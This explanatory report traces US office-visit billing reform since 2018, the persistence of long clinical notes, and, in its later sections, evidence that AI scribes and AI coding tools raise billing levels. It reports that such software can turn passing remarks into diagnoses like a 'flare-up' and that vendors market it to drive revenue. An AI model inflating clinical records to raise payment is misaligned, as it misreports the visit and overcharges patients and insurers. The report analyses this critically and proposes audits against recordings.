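In July 2018, CMS first proposed a flat $93 fee for level 2 to 5 visits by returning patients, which would have moved money between doctors. At 2018 prices, a level 3 visit would have paid $19 more, a level 4 visit $16 less, and a level 5 visit $55 (37%) less.

Medical societies reasonably objected that this would underpay doctors who treat complicated patients. A flat fee would also have rewarded clinics for favoring simple cases and doctors for splitting one long visit into two short ones. Two visits at $93 would have paid $186, compared with $148 for a single visit at level 5.

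CMS partly conceded in its final rule that November, which kept a separate fee for level 5 and delayed the single fee for levels 2 to 4 until 2021. Meanwhile, the AMA's coding panel wrote an alternative that kept a separate fee for every level but dropped the counting of history and examination. CMS adopted this plan in 2019, before the single fee took effect. Robeznieks, in *Streamline E/M documentation by targeting note bloat*, credits the result to a workgroup convened by the AMA, to CMS, and to a coalition of 170 state and specialty medical societies.

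The flat fee would have made payment mostly independent of the note. The AMA's plan still based payment on the note, but on a different part of it.

### How doctors choose a level now

*It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article for neurologists, explains that since 2021 doctors have set the level of an office visit by either medical decision making or time. Doctors still take whatever history and do whatever examination the case requires, but neither affects the level. The table uses the American Urological Association's grades and times for a returning patient and the 2026 Medicare fees listed by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2026).

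| Level | Decision making | Doctor's total time that day | Medicare fee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Straightforward | 10 to 19 minutes | $59 |
| 3 | Low | 20 to 29 minutes | $95 |
| 4 | Moderate | 30 to 39 minutes | $136 |
| 5 | High | 40 to 54 minutes | $192 |

The total time includes work before and after the visit, such as reading the record and writing the note. A doctor who bills by time can therefore still be paid more for a long note if it takes long enough to write.

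Decision making still depends on measures of problems, data and risk, now revised, and a visit must still reach a grade on two of the three to receive it. The data measure still counts items. In the AMA's table, each different test the doctor orders or reviews counts as one item, as do the notes from each outside source. Two items are enough for low complexity and three for moderate. A doctor can also reach the moderate grade without counting items, such as by interpreting an X-ray that another doctor performed or discussing the case with a clinician outside the practice.

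Under these rules, the short and long notes about the runny nose earn the same fee. The patient has one uncomplicated illness, the treatment is low risk, and the doctor reviewed no data, so both notes support level 3. The fifty-seven extra words, which were worth $35 in 2018, are now worth nothing. But the doctor could still reach level 4 in other ways:

| What the doctor does or writes | Problem | Data | Risk | Level | Fee in 2026 |
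|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | Low | None | Low | 3 | $95 |
| Long note | Low | None | Low | 3 | $95 |
| Prescribes a nasal spray and orders three different blood tests | Low | Moderate | Moderate | 4 | $136 |
| Prescribes the spray and describes the rhinitis as a chronic illness that has flared up | Moderate | None | Moderate | 4 | $136 |
| Spends 30 minutes on the patient that day | – | – | – | 4 | $136 |

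Needless blood tests do more damage than needless text, because somebody has to pay for them and the patient has to give blood. But an auditor can check whether a laboratory ran them. Calling the rhinitis a "flare-up" takes only a phrase, and it may well be accurate, since seasonal rhinitis does come back. An auditor checking the claim of thirty minutes has little evidence besides the doctor's own statement, unless the auditor asks for the software's logs.

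The new rules also help a doctor who writes a short note about a difficult case, because a hard decision is now enough on its own to justify a higher billing level, as long as the note explains it.

In January 2023 the AMA and CMS extended the approach to hospital stays and emergency departments. Emergency doctors can use only decision making, because they often look after several patients at once and would struggle to say how long they spent on each.

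### Levels rose but notes did not shrink

The first large national study was *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change*, by Apathy, Hare and colleagues (2022). From September 2020 through April 2021, they followed 303,547 doctors and other clinicians in 389 organizations that use Epic's software.

Billing changed immediately after the reform. Level 3 visits fell by 2.4 percentage points to 38.5% of the total, level 4 visits rose by 0.9 points to 40.9%, and level 5 visits rose by 1.9 points to 10.1%, a relative increase of more than a fifth. But Apathy and colleagues found no meaningful change in note length or in the time clinicians spent in the record.

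Billing shifted much more in some specialties than in others. In an article for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Apathy reports that dermatologists raised the share of visits they billed at level 4 from 22% to 34%, while endocrinologists raised their share of level 5 visits from 15% to 19%. He roughly estimates that the shift in levels alone would raise payments for these visits by 12% for dermatologists and 3% for primary care.

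The dermatologists' jump is probably not all upcoding. A dermatologist often examines the skin and little else, so the old rules made it hard to earn a high level from the examination. Under the new rules, prescribing a drug for a chronic skin disease that is not under control is enough for level 4. Part of the rise may be payment for decisions the old rules undervalued. Billing data can't distinguish this from upcoding, because a dermatologist who started describing stable eczema as a flare-up would produce the same figures.

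The quick change in levels shows that the people and software that choose codes had adjusted to the reform. An organization can retrain its billing staff and update the calculator that suggests a level, and both affect every doctor's next visit. Note length depends on each doctor's habits and personal templates, which take longer to change. Apathy, whose data covered only the first four months, suggests that clinicians may need more time to change how they write.

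### Two more years of notes

Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, followed notes for much longer. Working for Epic's research group, they analyzed 1.7 billion notes that 166,318 outpatient clinicians wrote between May 2020 and April 2023. These are some of their monthly averages:

| Month | Average length of a note (characters) |
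|---|---|
| May 2020 | 4,628 |
| December 2020 | 4,680 |
| December 2021 | 4,742 |
| December 2022 | 4,865 |
| April 2023 | 5,002 |

Notes grew by 8.1% over the three years, while the time clinicians spent writing each one fell by 11.1%, from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. Their output therefore rose from about 860 characters a minute to about 1,040. Clinicians are unlikely to have been typing that fast, so the software was probably supplying more of the text.

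The growth was about 2.7% a year, half the rate in Oregon between 2009 and 2018. This difference doesn't show that the reform slowed the growth of notes. Epic's notes had grown by only 1.1% in the seven months before the reform, or about 2% a year, so they show no slowdown in January 2021. The Oregon figures are also medians from a single medical center rather than national averages.

Bartelt and colleagues also found that about 40% of clinicians wrote shorter notes in 2023 than in 2020. Because those who cut the most came from many specialties, Bartelt and colleagues infer that clinicians in nearly any specialty can write shorter notes.

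That inference needs some care, because they ranked clinicians by how much their notes had changed. A clinician's average for any one year depends partly on chance, such as which patients came in or how many visits were by telephone. Because of this, someone with unusually short notes in 2020 would probably have written longer ones in 2023 even if nothing else had changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

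The figures fit regression to the mean at one end of the ranking. The tenth of clinicians whose notes grew most averaged only 3,601 characters in 2020, when every other tenth averaged between about 4,800 and 5,400. By 2023 they averaged 5,688, which was not far above the overall average. The tenth who cut the most went from 5,315 characters to 3,733. Their notes were only slightly longer than average in 2020, so regression to the mean explains less of that drop, and some of them may really have changed how they write. But chance alone would have led about half of all clinicians to shorten their notes, so the fact that 40% did is no evidence that the reform succeeded.

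Epic sells the software that inserts the text, so it has an interest in showing that notes take less time to write. It has less to gain from reporting that notes are getting longer, which makes that finding more believable. Epic had two teams analyze the question independently, and they reached similar conclusions, but both used Epic's own data, as did Apathy and colleagues.

### Seconds saved per visit

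Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, studied 18,392 physicians at 196 organizations that use a records system from another vendor, Cerner. They measured time rather than note length.

In the first four months after the reform, three of the four specialties they studied spent about as long on documentation as before, and family doctors spent 4.8 seconds more per visit. The savings appeared only when the researchers compared the last four months of 2021 with the same months of 2020:

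| Specialty | Minutes per visit, late 2020 | Minutes per visit, late 2021 | Seconds saved | Percentage saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 5.66 | 5.43 | 13.8 | 4.1% |
| Internal medicine | 5.99 | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.5% |
| Cardiology | 4.39 | 4.18 | 12.6 | 4.8% |
| Orthopedics | 2.53 | 2.43 | 6.6 | 4.3% |

All four fell short of the 19 seconds CMS had predicted. Maisel and colleagues also note that documentation time had been falling slightly before the reform, so some of the saving might have happened without it.

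The percentages also suggest that the reform did not cause the savings. The study covers these specialties because they differ in how many E/M visits they bill, with family and internal medicine at the top and orthopedics at the bottom. If the reform had caused the savings, family doctors should have saved proportionally more than orthopedists. Instead, all four groups saved between 4% and 5%, which looks more like a general trend, such as doctors getting used to the software.

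### What would have happened without the reform?

All three national studies compare the same clinicians or organizations before and after January 2021, with no control group. One would have been hard to find, because the new codes applied to office visits throughout the country on the same day, and to private insurers as well as Medicare. Hospital doctors stayed under the old rules for two more years, so their notes could have served as a rough comparison, but none of the studies used them.

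The pandemic makes the comparison harder because the "before" period in Apathy's and Maisel's studies was the autumn of 2020, when many patients were avoiding clinics or seeing their doctors by video. In the Cerner data, family doctors went from 44 visits a week that autumn to 48 in early 2021. If patients came back with problems they had put off, or came in person and had a full examination, their notes would have grown for reasons unrelated to billing. That growth could have hidden a small reduction in note length caused by the reform.

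The reform is much less likely to have shortened notes a lot. If doctors had been writing most of the extra text in American notes to reach a billing level at each visit, that text should have started to disappear in 2021, and the pandemic probably could not have hidden such a large change for more than two years.

### Did the contents of notes change?

A note can stay the same length while its contents improve. None of the national studies measured the parts of the note separately, so a doctor who cut the review of systems and wrote more about the diagnosis would look the same in their data as one who changed nothing.

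Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, looked for this kind of shift by surveying 87 primary care physicians at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). In March 2022, 84% said the reform had reduced the time and effort they spent on the review of systems, and 41% said the same of the history of present illness and the examination. The physicians also rated, from 1 to 10, how far their documentation served patient care rather than billing. The average rating rose from 5.7 in 2020 to 6.3 in 2022.

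In the software's logs, median documentation time fell only from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes per visit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.051 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.10. Physicians who thought they had saved time had not saved measurably more time than the others.

Maisel and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have been less mental effort rather than less time. That is plausible, since doctors no longer have to remember "4, 2, 1". But UCSF had taught these physicians the new rules, including which sections no longer counted, so some may have reported the change they had learned to expect. The AMA, which helped write the reform, funded the study and had employed three of its researchers.

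For the assessment and plan, 27% of the physicians reported spending more time and effort, and only 5% reported less. The researchers treated this section as a comparison that the reform had not targeted, but the billing level now depends on decision making, which doctors usually explain in the assessment and plan. Some physicians may therefore have moved their effort to the part of the note that had started to earn money. This might be an improvement, because the plan is the part that colleagues actually read. The shift would also help explain why notes did not get shorter.

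### Rewriting the templates

A few organizations redesigned their notes in response to the new rules rather than only announcing them. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, rewrote the note templates in its nine emergency departments when the rules began to apply there in January 2023. *New Coding Guidelines Reduce Emergency Department Note Bloat But More Work Is Needed* (Marshall et al., 2023) describes the results, and EB Medicine, a publisher for emergency clinicians, summarizes the paper.

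The redesigned templates used hyperlinks in place of the patient's medical, surgical, social and family histories, and in place of laboratory and radiology results, which clinicians had been adding to notes themselves. They also made the review of systems an optional part of the history of present illness. After these changes, the average note had 1,195 words, 872 fewer than before.

That is a cut of 42% from 2,067 words, the highest of the earlier averages. Measured from the lowest, 1,783 words, the cut would be 588 words, or 33%. Both cuts are far larger than anything in the national office data.

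The time spent on each note fell from 4.80 to 4.44 minutes, a difference of about 22 seconds that was not significant. If the missing 872 words had taken those 22 seconds to produce, clinicians would have been adding about 40 words a second, so the text must have taken them almost no time to add.

The new rules and the new templates took effect together, so the study can't separate their effects, and it had no comparison group. But office doctors had received similar rules two years earlier, mostly without new templates, and their notes kept growing. So the templates probably account for most of the shortening at Geisinger, while the rules made it safe to change the templates. Some of the deleted text, such as the laboratory results, had never been a counted element, although it could support the data part of decision making.

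Nobody measured whether the shorter notes caused problems. The information is still in the record, but doctors who need a patient's surgical history now have to click a link to see it, and some will not.

A redesign in primary care had much weaker results. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices* describes an academic medical center that prepared for the 2021 rules with new templates, an online course, emails and talks at department meetings. The templates left out information available elsewhere in the record, such as medication lists. Across 64 clinicians in its faculty primary care clinics, time spent on notes fell by 0.84 minutes per appointment, or 7.8%, but the notes did not get significantly shorter.

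Notes got shorter among clinicians who used the new templates, compared with those who did not. This is only modest evidence for the templates, because clinicians chose whether to use them, and those who wanted shorter notes were presumably more likely to try. The study counted anyone who used a template even once as a user. Clinicians who copied the new design into their own templates counted as non-users, which would make the templates look less effective than they were.

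The main difference from Geisinger may be that clinicians had to opt in. Over the year, 120 clinicians used the main template 31,480 times, which is fewer than 2% of the center's more than two million annual outpatient visits. When the researchers asked non-users why, they most often said they preferred their own templates (45% of the reasons given). Another 20% of the reasons were that they had not known about the new one. Geisinger changed the template its clinicians were already using, so the shorter note became the default.

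Templates could shorten notes even under the old rules. Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, gave first-year residents at four academic medical centers a teaching session and a new template for their daily hospital notes. Compared with 100 notes from before the change, 100 notes from after it scored higher for quality, had about 25% fewer lines, and were finished more than an hour earlier in the day. The study had no control group, and residents improve during their first year anyway, though their notes don't usually get shorter. The results still suggest that a good part of the earlier notes had never been necessary for payment.

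Epic's data fit the idea that templates matter. In the 30 organizations whose notes shrank by at least 5%, the templated share of the text fell from 59.6% to 57.2%. The copied share rose slightly, from 15.2% to 15.4%, although Bartelt and colleagues write that organizations with shrinking notes had cut back on both templates and copying. In the 167 organizations whose notes grew by at least 5%, the copied share rose more, from 17.1% to 18.9%.

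### Why the long notes stayed

Old templates are the best-supported explanation. Kevin Hopkins, a family physician who advises the AMA, tells Robeznieks that editing a template takes time and sometimes an IT specialist's help. Doctors therefore delete the same unwanted lines from note after note, or leave them in. This explanation fits the primary care clinicians who kept their own templates and the large drop at Geisinger after somebody changed the default.

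Hopkins also thinks that most physicians don't know about the reform. This may be true in small practices, but it can't be the whole explanation. At UCSF, about 90% of the physicians surveyed were at least somewhat familiar with the new rules, and they still spent about as long on their notes as before. Billing levels also couldn't have shifted nationally within four months if nobody had known about the reform.

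Cautious compliance staff may be another obstacle. Hopkins advises doctors who are told that a regulation requires some piece of text to ask, "Can you show me that regulation?", which suggests that sometimes no such regulation exists. The staff's caution is understandable, because a compliance officer may get the blame for a failed audit but seldom for a long note. There is little evidence on how often such staff block changes. Billing or coding specialists helped with the redesign at both Geisinger and the primary care clinics, so it is possible to get their support.

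The reform left the other reasons for documentation in place. Lawyers, quality programs and colleagues want the same things from a note as they did in 2020, so the malpractice and quality explanations both imply no change in 2021, which is what happened. Geisinger's experience is some evidence against them, because its clinicians cut at least a third of the text in their notes, and much of that text must not have seemed essential to anyone. But a malpractice suit can take years to reach court, and the study ended in June 2023.

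A longer follow-up might show a decline in note length, but none had appeared by April 2023. About 70% of the growth that Bartelt and colleagues measured came after December 2021, when doctors had had a year to adjust. If habits from training are the cause, a decline might take decades, especially because new doctors have to learn from other doctors' templates.

The old billing rules may still have caused the original growth in note length, since templates built to satisfy those rules can stay in use after the rules are gone.

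### From a flat add-on to a percentage

Since 2024, Medicare has paid extra for certain office visits through an add-on code, G2211, according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary CY 2026*. Noridian, a Medicare contractor, explains in its notice *Complexity Add-on Code G2211* that the code pays for taking continuing responsibility for a patient's care, not for how sick the patient is. In 2026 it adds $17.37 to a visit of any level.

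On January 1, 2027, a percentage increase will replace the flat add-on. *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay* (Littrell, 2026) reports that doctors will attach a modifier called B1, which raises the fee for the visit by 16%. Doctors in some accountable care organizations, groups that take responsibility for the total cost of their patients' care, can instead use B2, which raises the fee by 32%. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) states that the aim is an equal percentage increase at every visit level. The flat add-on is 18% of the fee at level 3 but 13% at level 4.

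Adding a flat sum to each level's payment doesn't change the gap between levels, but adding a percentage widens it. The 2027 figures below are estimates, calculated by converting the relative values CMS proposed in July, as listed by the American Urological Association, to dollars at the final conversion factor of $32.63.

| Returning patient | 2026, with or without G2211 | 2027, no modifier | 2027, with B1 | 2027, with B2 |
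|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 fee | $95.19, or $112.56 with G2211 | $92.67 | $107.50 | $122.32 |
| Level 4 fee | $135.61, or $152.98 with G2211 | $131.83 | $152.92 | $174.01 |
| Level 5 fee | $192.39, or $209.76 with G2211 | $183.38 | $212.72 | $242.06 |
| Gap between levels 3 and 4 | $40.42 | $39.16 | $45.42 | $51.69 |
| Gap between levels 4 and 5 | $56.78 | $51.55 | $59.80 | $68.05 |

For a visit that qualifies for the extra payment, moving from level 3 to level 4 will bring in about $5 (12%) more than it does now. With B2, the increase is about $11. Many employers pay doctors by "work units" rather than by the fee, and the effect there is similar. ECG Management Consultants' *Analysis of the Proposed 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* shows the gap between levels 3 and 4 growing from 0.62 to 0.72 units with the 16% modifier.

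None of this money rewards a longer examination, because the examination no longer affects the billing level. The money slightly increases the reward for things that do affect it, such as a third test, a prescription or a thirtieth minute spent on the visit.

The system-wide effect should be small. According to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), doctors would report the 16% modifier in the same circumstances as G2211. In a letter to Medicare officials, the AMA (2025) estimated that doctors billed G2211 with about 11% of office visits in 2024, far below the 38% that CMS had assumed. If that share holds, the gap between levels 3 and 4 will shrink by about a dollar for most visits.

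## AI scribes, note length and higher billing levels

Epic's figures on note length stop in April 2023. That summer, several large academic health systems began offering their doctors AI scribes, software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. Templates had already made routine findings quick to record, but they were less useful for describing a particular patient's problem or the reasons for a decision. An AI scribe can draft those parts too, and since 2021 they have been the parts of an office note that can support a higher visit level.

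### From a recording to a draft note

Speech recognition turns the conversation into text, and a language model picks out what is clinically relevant and arranges it as a note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Stanford's emergency department. The doctor records the visit with a phone app. Within minutes of the recording ending, Microsoft's DAX Copilot fills in four sections: the history of present illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The doctor can place these inside an existing template. Another section states that the patient knew about the recording and that the doctor reviewed the draft.

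An extra sentence now takes the doctor only seconds to read, or no time if the doctor signs without reading, but it can still raise the payment for the visit. In the runny-nose example, once the doctor had prescribed a nasal spray, a phrase about a flare-up was enough to move the visit from level 3 to level 4.

The patient may well have mentioned the same symptoms in earlier springs, and a hurried doctor might have left that out. A scribe that includes it makes the note more accurate. But the scribe could also turn a passing remark into a "flare-up" that the doctor never diagnosed, and a busy doctor might not notice.

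Some vendors design their products with billing in mind. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, quote a funding announcement in which Ambience Healthcare promised that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Doximity gives its scribe away. Dai and his co-authors infer that plain transcription is becoming a commodity, so vendors will compete on how well their notes support higher-complexity codes. A vendor can build that support into every customer's notes at once, whereas the surgeon who designed templates to "hit them all" did something similar by hand for one department.

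### Do the notes get longer?

*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 on AI scribes in real clinics. Six studies met its criteria, and only two of them measured note length. In one, 12 dermatologists' notes were 30 to 50 words longer with the scribe than when they wrote by hand, while the part the doctors wrote themselves shrank by nearly half. In the other, the notes of 19 primary care clinicians who used the scribe for most of their visits grew by 542 characters. Both groups were small, and the 19 were the heaviest users among 110 clinicians.

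*Ambient scribe in general practice* also found longer notes, in a before-and-after study in which observers in the room timed the work. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation with the scribe. The study is unusual in describing how the content of the notes changed. They included more examination findings and more plans, but fewer symptoms. Of these, only the plans could help support a higher billing level in the United States.

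In the Stanford study, by contrast, notes were shorter with the scribe. Preiksaitis and colleagues compared 1,881 emergency visits with the scribe to 8,463 without it. Notes averaged 9,442 characters with the scribe and 11,087 without. But doctors chose at each visit whether to use it, and they used it more for younger patients, less urgent patients and video visits, all of which tend to have shorter notes. Adjusting for these differences and for each doctor's habits reduced the gap from 1,645 characters to 690, with a margin of error of about 400.

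Measured differences explained more than half of the original gap, so unmeasured ones could explain some of the rest. The researchers found little sign that doctors had saved the scribe for easy cases. They checked, for example, whether doctors also spent less time entering orders. Shorter notes may not be better. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covers earlier work from the same department, points out that the software could be leaving out relevant material. It also describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which doctors added more of their own text to an AI scribe's notes than to a human scribe's.

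*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, November 2026) summarized a quality improvement study that associated AI scribe use with longer notes and modestly less time spent writing them. Epic's data showed the same combination between 2020 and 2023, when templates and copying were the main ways to add text with little effort.

The results may differ because the notes started at different lengths. Even without a scribe, Stanford's emergency notes were more than twice as long as the average outpatient note in Epic's data, so replacing a long template with a scribe's draft could easily shorten them, while replacing a few typed lines will make a note longer. None of these studies tested this explanation. If it is right, scribes move notes towards the length the vendor has chosen, whether or not a doctor's earlier notes were bloated.

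### Revenue per clinician

The best evidence on billing compares clinicians who adopted a scribe with colleagues who did not. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million office visits with 1,565 physicians at UCSF, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters' weekly relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare converts into fees, rose by 1.81 more than non-adopters' did over the same period. The difference is worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. A gift from Ken and Kathy Hao paid for part of the work, according to UCSF.

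UCSF reported gains of 5.8% in RVUs and 2.8% in visits, so about half of the extra revenue came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit. The increase per visit was small, at 0.04 RVUs or about $1.30, which is what a clinic would gain if one visit in thirty moved from level 3 to level 4. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for visit length and patients' other illnesses, so longer visits or sicker patients are unlikely to explain the increase. They could not tell whether physicians had provided more services, coded the same services more accurately, or upcoded.

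Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, used a similar design at five academic centers, including UCSF, with 1,809 adopters and 6,772 other clinicians. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care and saw about one more patient every two weeks. Their E/M visits brought in an extra $167 a month at Medicare's rates. The researchers suggest that the extra revenue came from the added visits, a shift towards levels 4 and 5, or both.

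The added visits could account for all of it. Half a visit a week is about two a month, which would bring in roughly $200 even if Medicare paid for every one at level 3. The margins of error don't rule out a small rise in levels, but the study offers no real evidence of one. A Wisconsin health endowment, a federal agency and the Hao gift supported the work. One of the five centers, Mass General Brigham, had invested in Abridge, which sold one of the scribes in use.

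Two smaller studies had different results on revenue. A study in Kanaparthy's review matched 99 scribe users with 76 similar clinicians and found no gain in billing productivity. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that primary care clinicians at a Massachusetts health system brought in more revenue after adopting a scribe, but that program combined the software with a virtual scribe, so the software may not account for the whole increase.

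In all the adopter studies, clinicians mostly chose whether to use the scribe. A doctor who wants to see more patients, or who has recently become interested in billing, may be more likely to sign up. Holmgren and colleagues found similar trends in the two groups before adoption, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Vendors advertise much larger gains. Dai and his co-authors cite a report from Abridge that physicians' work RVUs rose 11% at Riverside Health in Virginia. HLTH (2026), an industry publisher, mentions a vendor that advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, more than four times the UCSF estimate. Some of the difference could be legitimate, since private insurers often pay more than Medicare and some products also search the chart for unbilled diagnoses. But vendors can choose which customers to write about, unlike the academic studies, which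 had to include everyone who adopted.

### Six health systems, no comparison

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the health care data company Trilliant Health, uses insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5, the top two levels, rose in all six systems, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The share for new patients rose by 13 to 20 points, reaching 80% in one system.

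These changes are much bigger than any in the adopter studies, and most of them probably have causes other than AI scribes. The period begins years before scribes became common and includes the 2021 reform, which raised billing levels within months. Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without scribes. Its earlier research found that the share of visits billed at level 4 across physicians' offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so a large part of the increase was industry-wide.

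Trilliant thinks the most likely cause is fuller documentation rather than fraud, because fraud would require "some amount of conspiratorial activity" among vendors or unrelated health systems. That doesn't follow, because the six systems face the same fee schedule and can buy similar products from the same few vendors. Their billing levels could rise together without anyone conspiring or even intending to overcharge.

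### What the Blue Cross totals count

Insurers have put much larger sums on AI in hospital billing. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers, published two analyses in 2026, both based on its members' claims. The headlines gave $2.3 billion in March and $942 million in September, which can look like a downward revision. In fact the two totals count different things:

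| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose spending | A projection for the whole country | Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans only |
| Type of care | Inpatient and outpatient | Inpatient stays coded as complex |
| Period of the claims | Spring 2022 to early 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Total | $663 million inpatient, at least $1.67 billion outpatient | $942 million |

The inpatient figures are still hard to reconcile, because the September figure is larger but covers only some of the country's insurers. BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, the March report, compared spending in 2024–2025 with what the same admissions would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. The September figure may count excess spending over a longer period or include more diagnoses. Adding the two figures together or treating the difference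 between them as a trend would be a mistake.

Neither total is strong evidence about scribes or note length, because hospital payment depends on diagnoses rather than visit levels, and most of the suspected tools search a patient's chart for conditions to bill. About 70% of the September total came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). BCBSA says that a single laboratory value can support such a diagnosis. Software that finds one low blood count can therefore raise the bill while adding at most a line to the note.

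The link to AI is also indirect. DHInsights points out that the March analysis does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* compares one hospital with others in its state. That hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced that it was switching to AI, against 0.9% at the others. But the insurers picked this hospital as an example. BCBSA also cites a 2023 survey in which 46% of hospitals and health systems already used AI for billing, coding or claims, so some of the other hospitals may have been using it too.

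Becker's *BCBS study* reports that the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anemia from blood loss rose from about 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% in early 2025 at the tenth of hospitals where complexity had grown fastest. A steep rise is expected in hospitals selected for their growth, but a tripling in under three years still needs an explanation. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* adds that many of the patients never received a blood transfusion.

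### More care, better records or inflated bills?

The insurers argue that sicker patients would receive more treatment, and that the claims do not show this. Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, asked reporters why coding would diverge between two similar hospitals with similar patients. She allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

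The American Hospital Association (AHA) replies that patients really are sicker. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an aging population, more chronic disease, and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. It adds that hospitals have legal and contractual duties to code correctly. These trends are good reasons to expect some increase in complexity, but they don't explain the maternity figures, because women giving birth were not much older in 2025 than in 2022 and most still give birth in a hospital.

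Vendors have a better answer for that case. They can say the patient already had anemia and nobody billed for it. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation. Dai and his co-authors, who are not vendors, agree that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions and understate how complex a decision was. In one study they cite, oncologists' documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with an AI scribe.

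If that is right, the higher bills may be correct even though care has not changed. A hospital that starts recording a condition it was already treating will show a new diagnosis but no new treatment, so both sides would predict the insurers' finding of "no more treatment". That finding is evidence against the claim that patients have become sicker, but much weaker evidence against the claim that records used to be incomplete.

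For office visits, the dispute is often about which problems the doctor addressed. A patient may mention an old knee injury while talking about something else. A scribe that lists the injury under the assessment has recorded the conversation correctly, but the injury should not raise the visit level unless the doctor addressed it. The extra diagnosis in the oncologists' notes could be a problem the doctor addressed or one that only came up in conversation.

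An AI scribe that only corrects coding mistakes should lower some bills as well as raise others. HHS OIG's coders reviewed claims from 2010 and found more coded too high than too low. Some of the high codes may have been right for the visit and lacked only documentation, which a scribe would supply, but others were presumably wrong. A scribe that raises many billing levels and rarely lowers one is probably doing more than correcting mistakes. Vendors could easily publish how often their scribes raise and lower levels.

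### Checking codes against the visit

Treatment data can at least rule out the weakest claims. For the maternity patients, a researcher could check for iron prescriptions and repeat blood tests as well as transfusions, since doctors often manage milder anemia without giving blood. If nobody treated the anemia, checked on it or mentioned it at discharge, it is hard to see why the hospital should be paid for it. But treatment is a poor test of how difficult an office visit was, because a doctor who considers a risky drug and decides against it has made a difficult decision that doesn't appear in the claims.

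Outcomes would show whether patients coded as complex are still as sick as they used to be. If newly coded patients die or return to the hospital less often than complex patients did in 2022, the category now includes milder cases, and the insurer is paying the old price for them. This would justify a lower payment even if every diagnosis were correct, but it wouldn't show whether the coding was honest.

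Recordings are the most direct evidence of what was said during a visit, and AI scribes make them routinely. Dai and his co-authors recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Trilliant proposes something similar for insurers that suspect a false claim. With the recording, an auditor could check whether the patient with the runny nose ever mentioned earlier springs, without the observers that Berdahl and colleagues needed.

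Even an audio recording cannot confirm an examination that the doctor performed in silence, and it can show that someone mentioned a problem but not that the problem needed attention. Doctors may also learn to say phrases that support higher billing aloud for the software to pick up. Doing this in front of the patient would take more nerve than clicking a template, but a phrase like "your allergies have flared up" is easy to say.

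The most convincing study would assign AI scribes at random and have coders set the visit level from the recording, without knowing what the doctor billed. Comparing the coders' levels with the billed levels in both groups would show whether scribes make billing more accurate or push it too high. Rotenstein and colleagues mention two randomized trials of AI scribes, so such a trial is feasible, but the results they cite concern time rather than billing.

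Claim denials are a much weaker check. Holmgren and colleagues found that adopters' claims were denied no more often than other physicians'. Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* quotes a Stanford editorial that concluded scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity". As with the hospital audits, a claim that the note supports will usually pass, whether or not the note is true. The denial data also end in April 2025, before one large insurer changed how it pays for high-level visits.

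### Automatic downcoding

In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Dai and his co-authors report that Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews. Insurers can also audit more claims or cut their basic rates when contracts come up for renewal.

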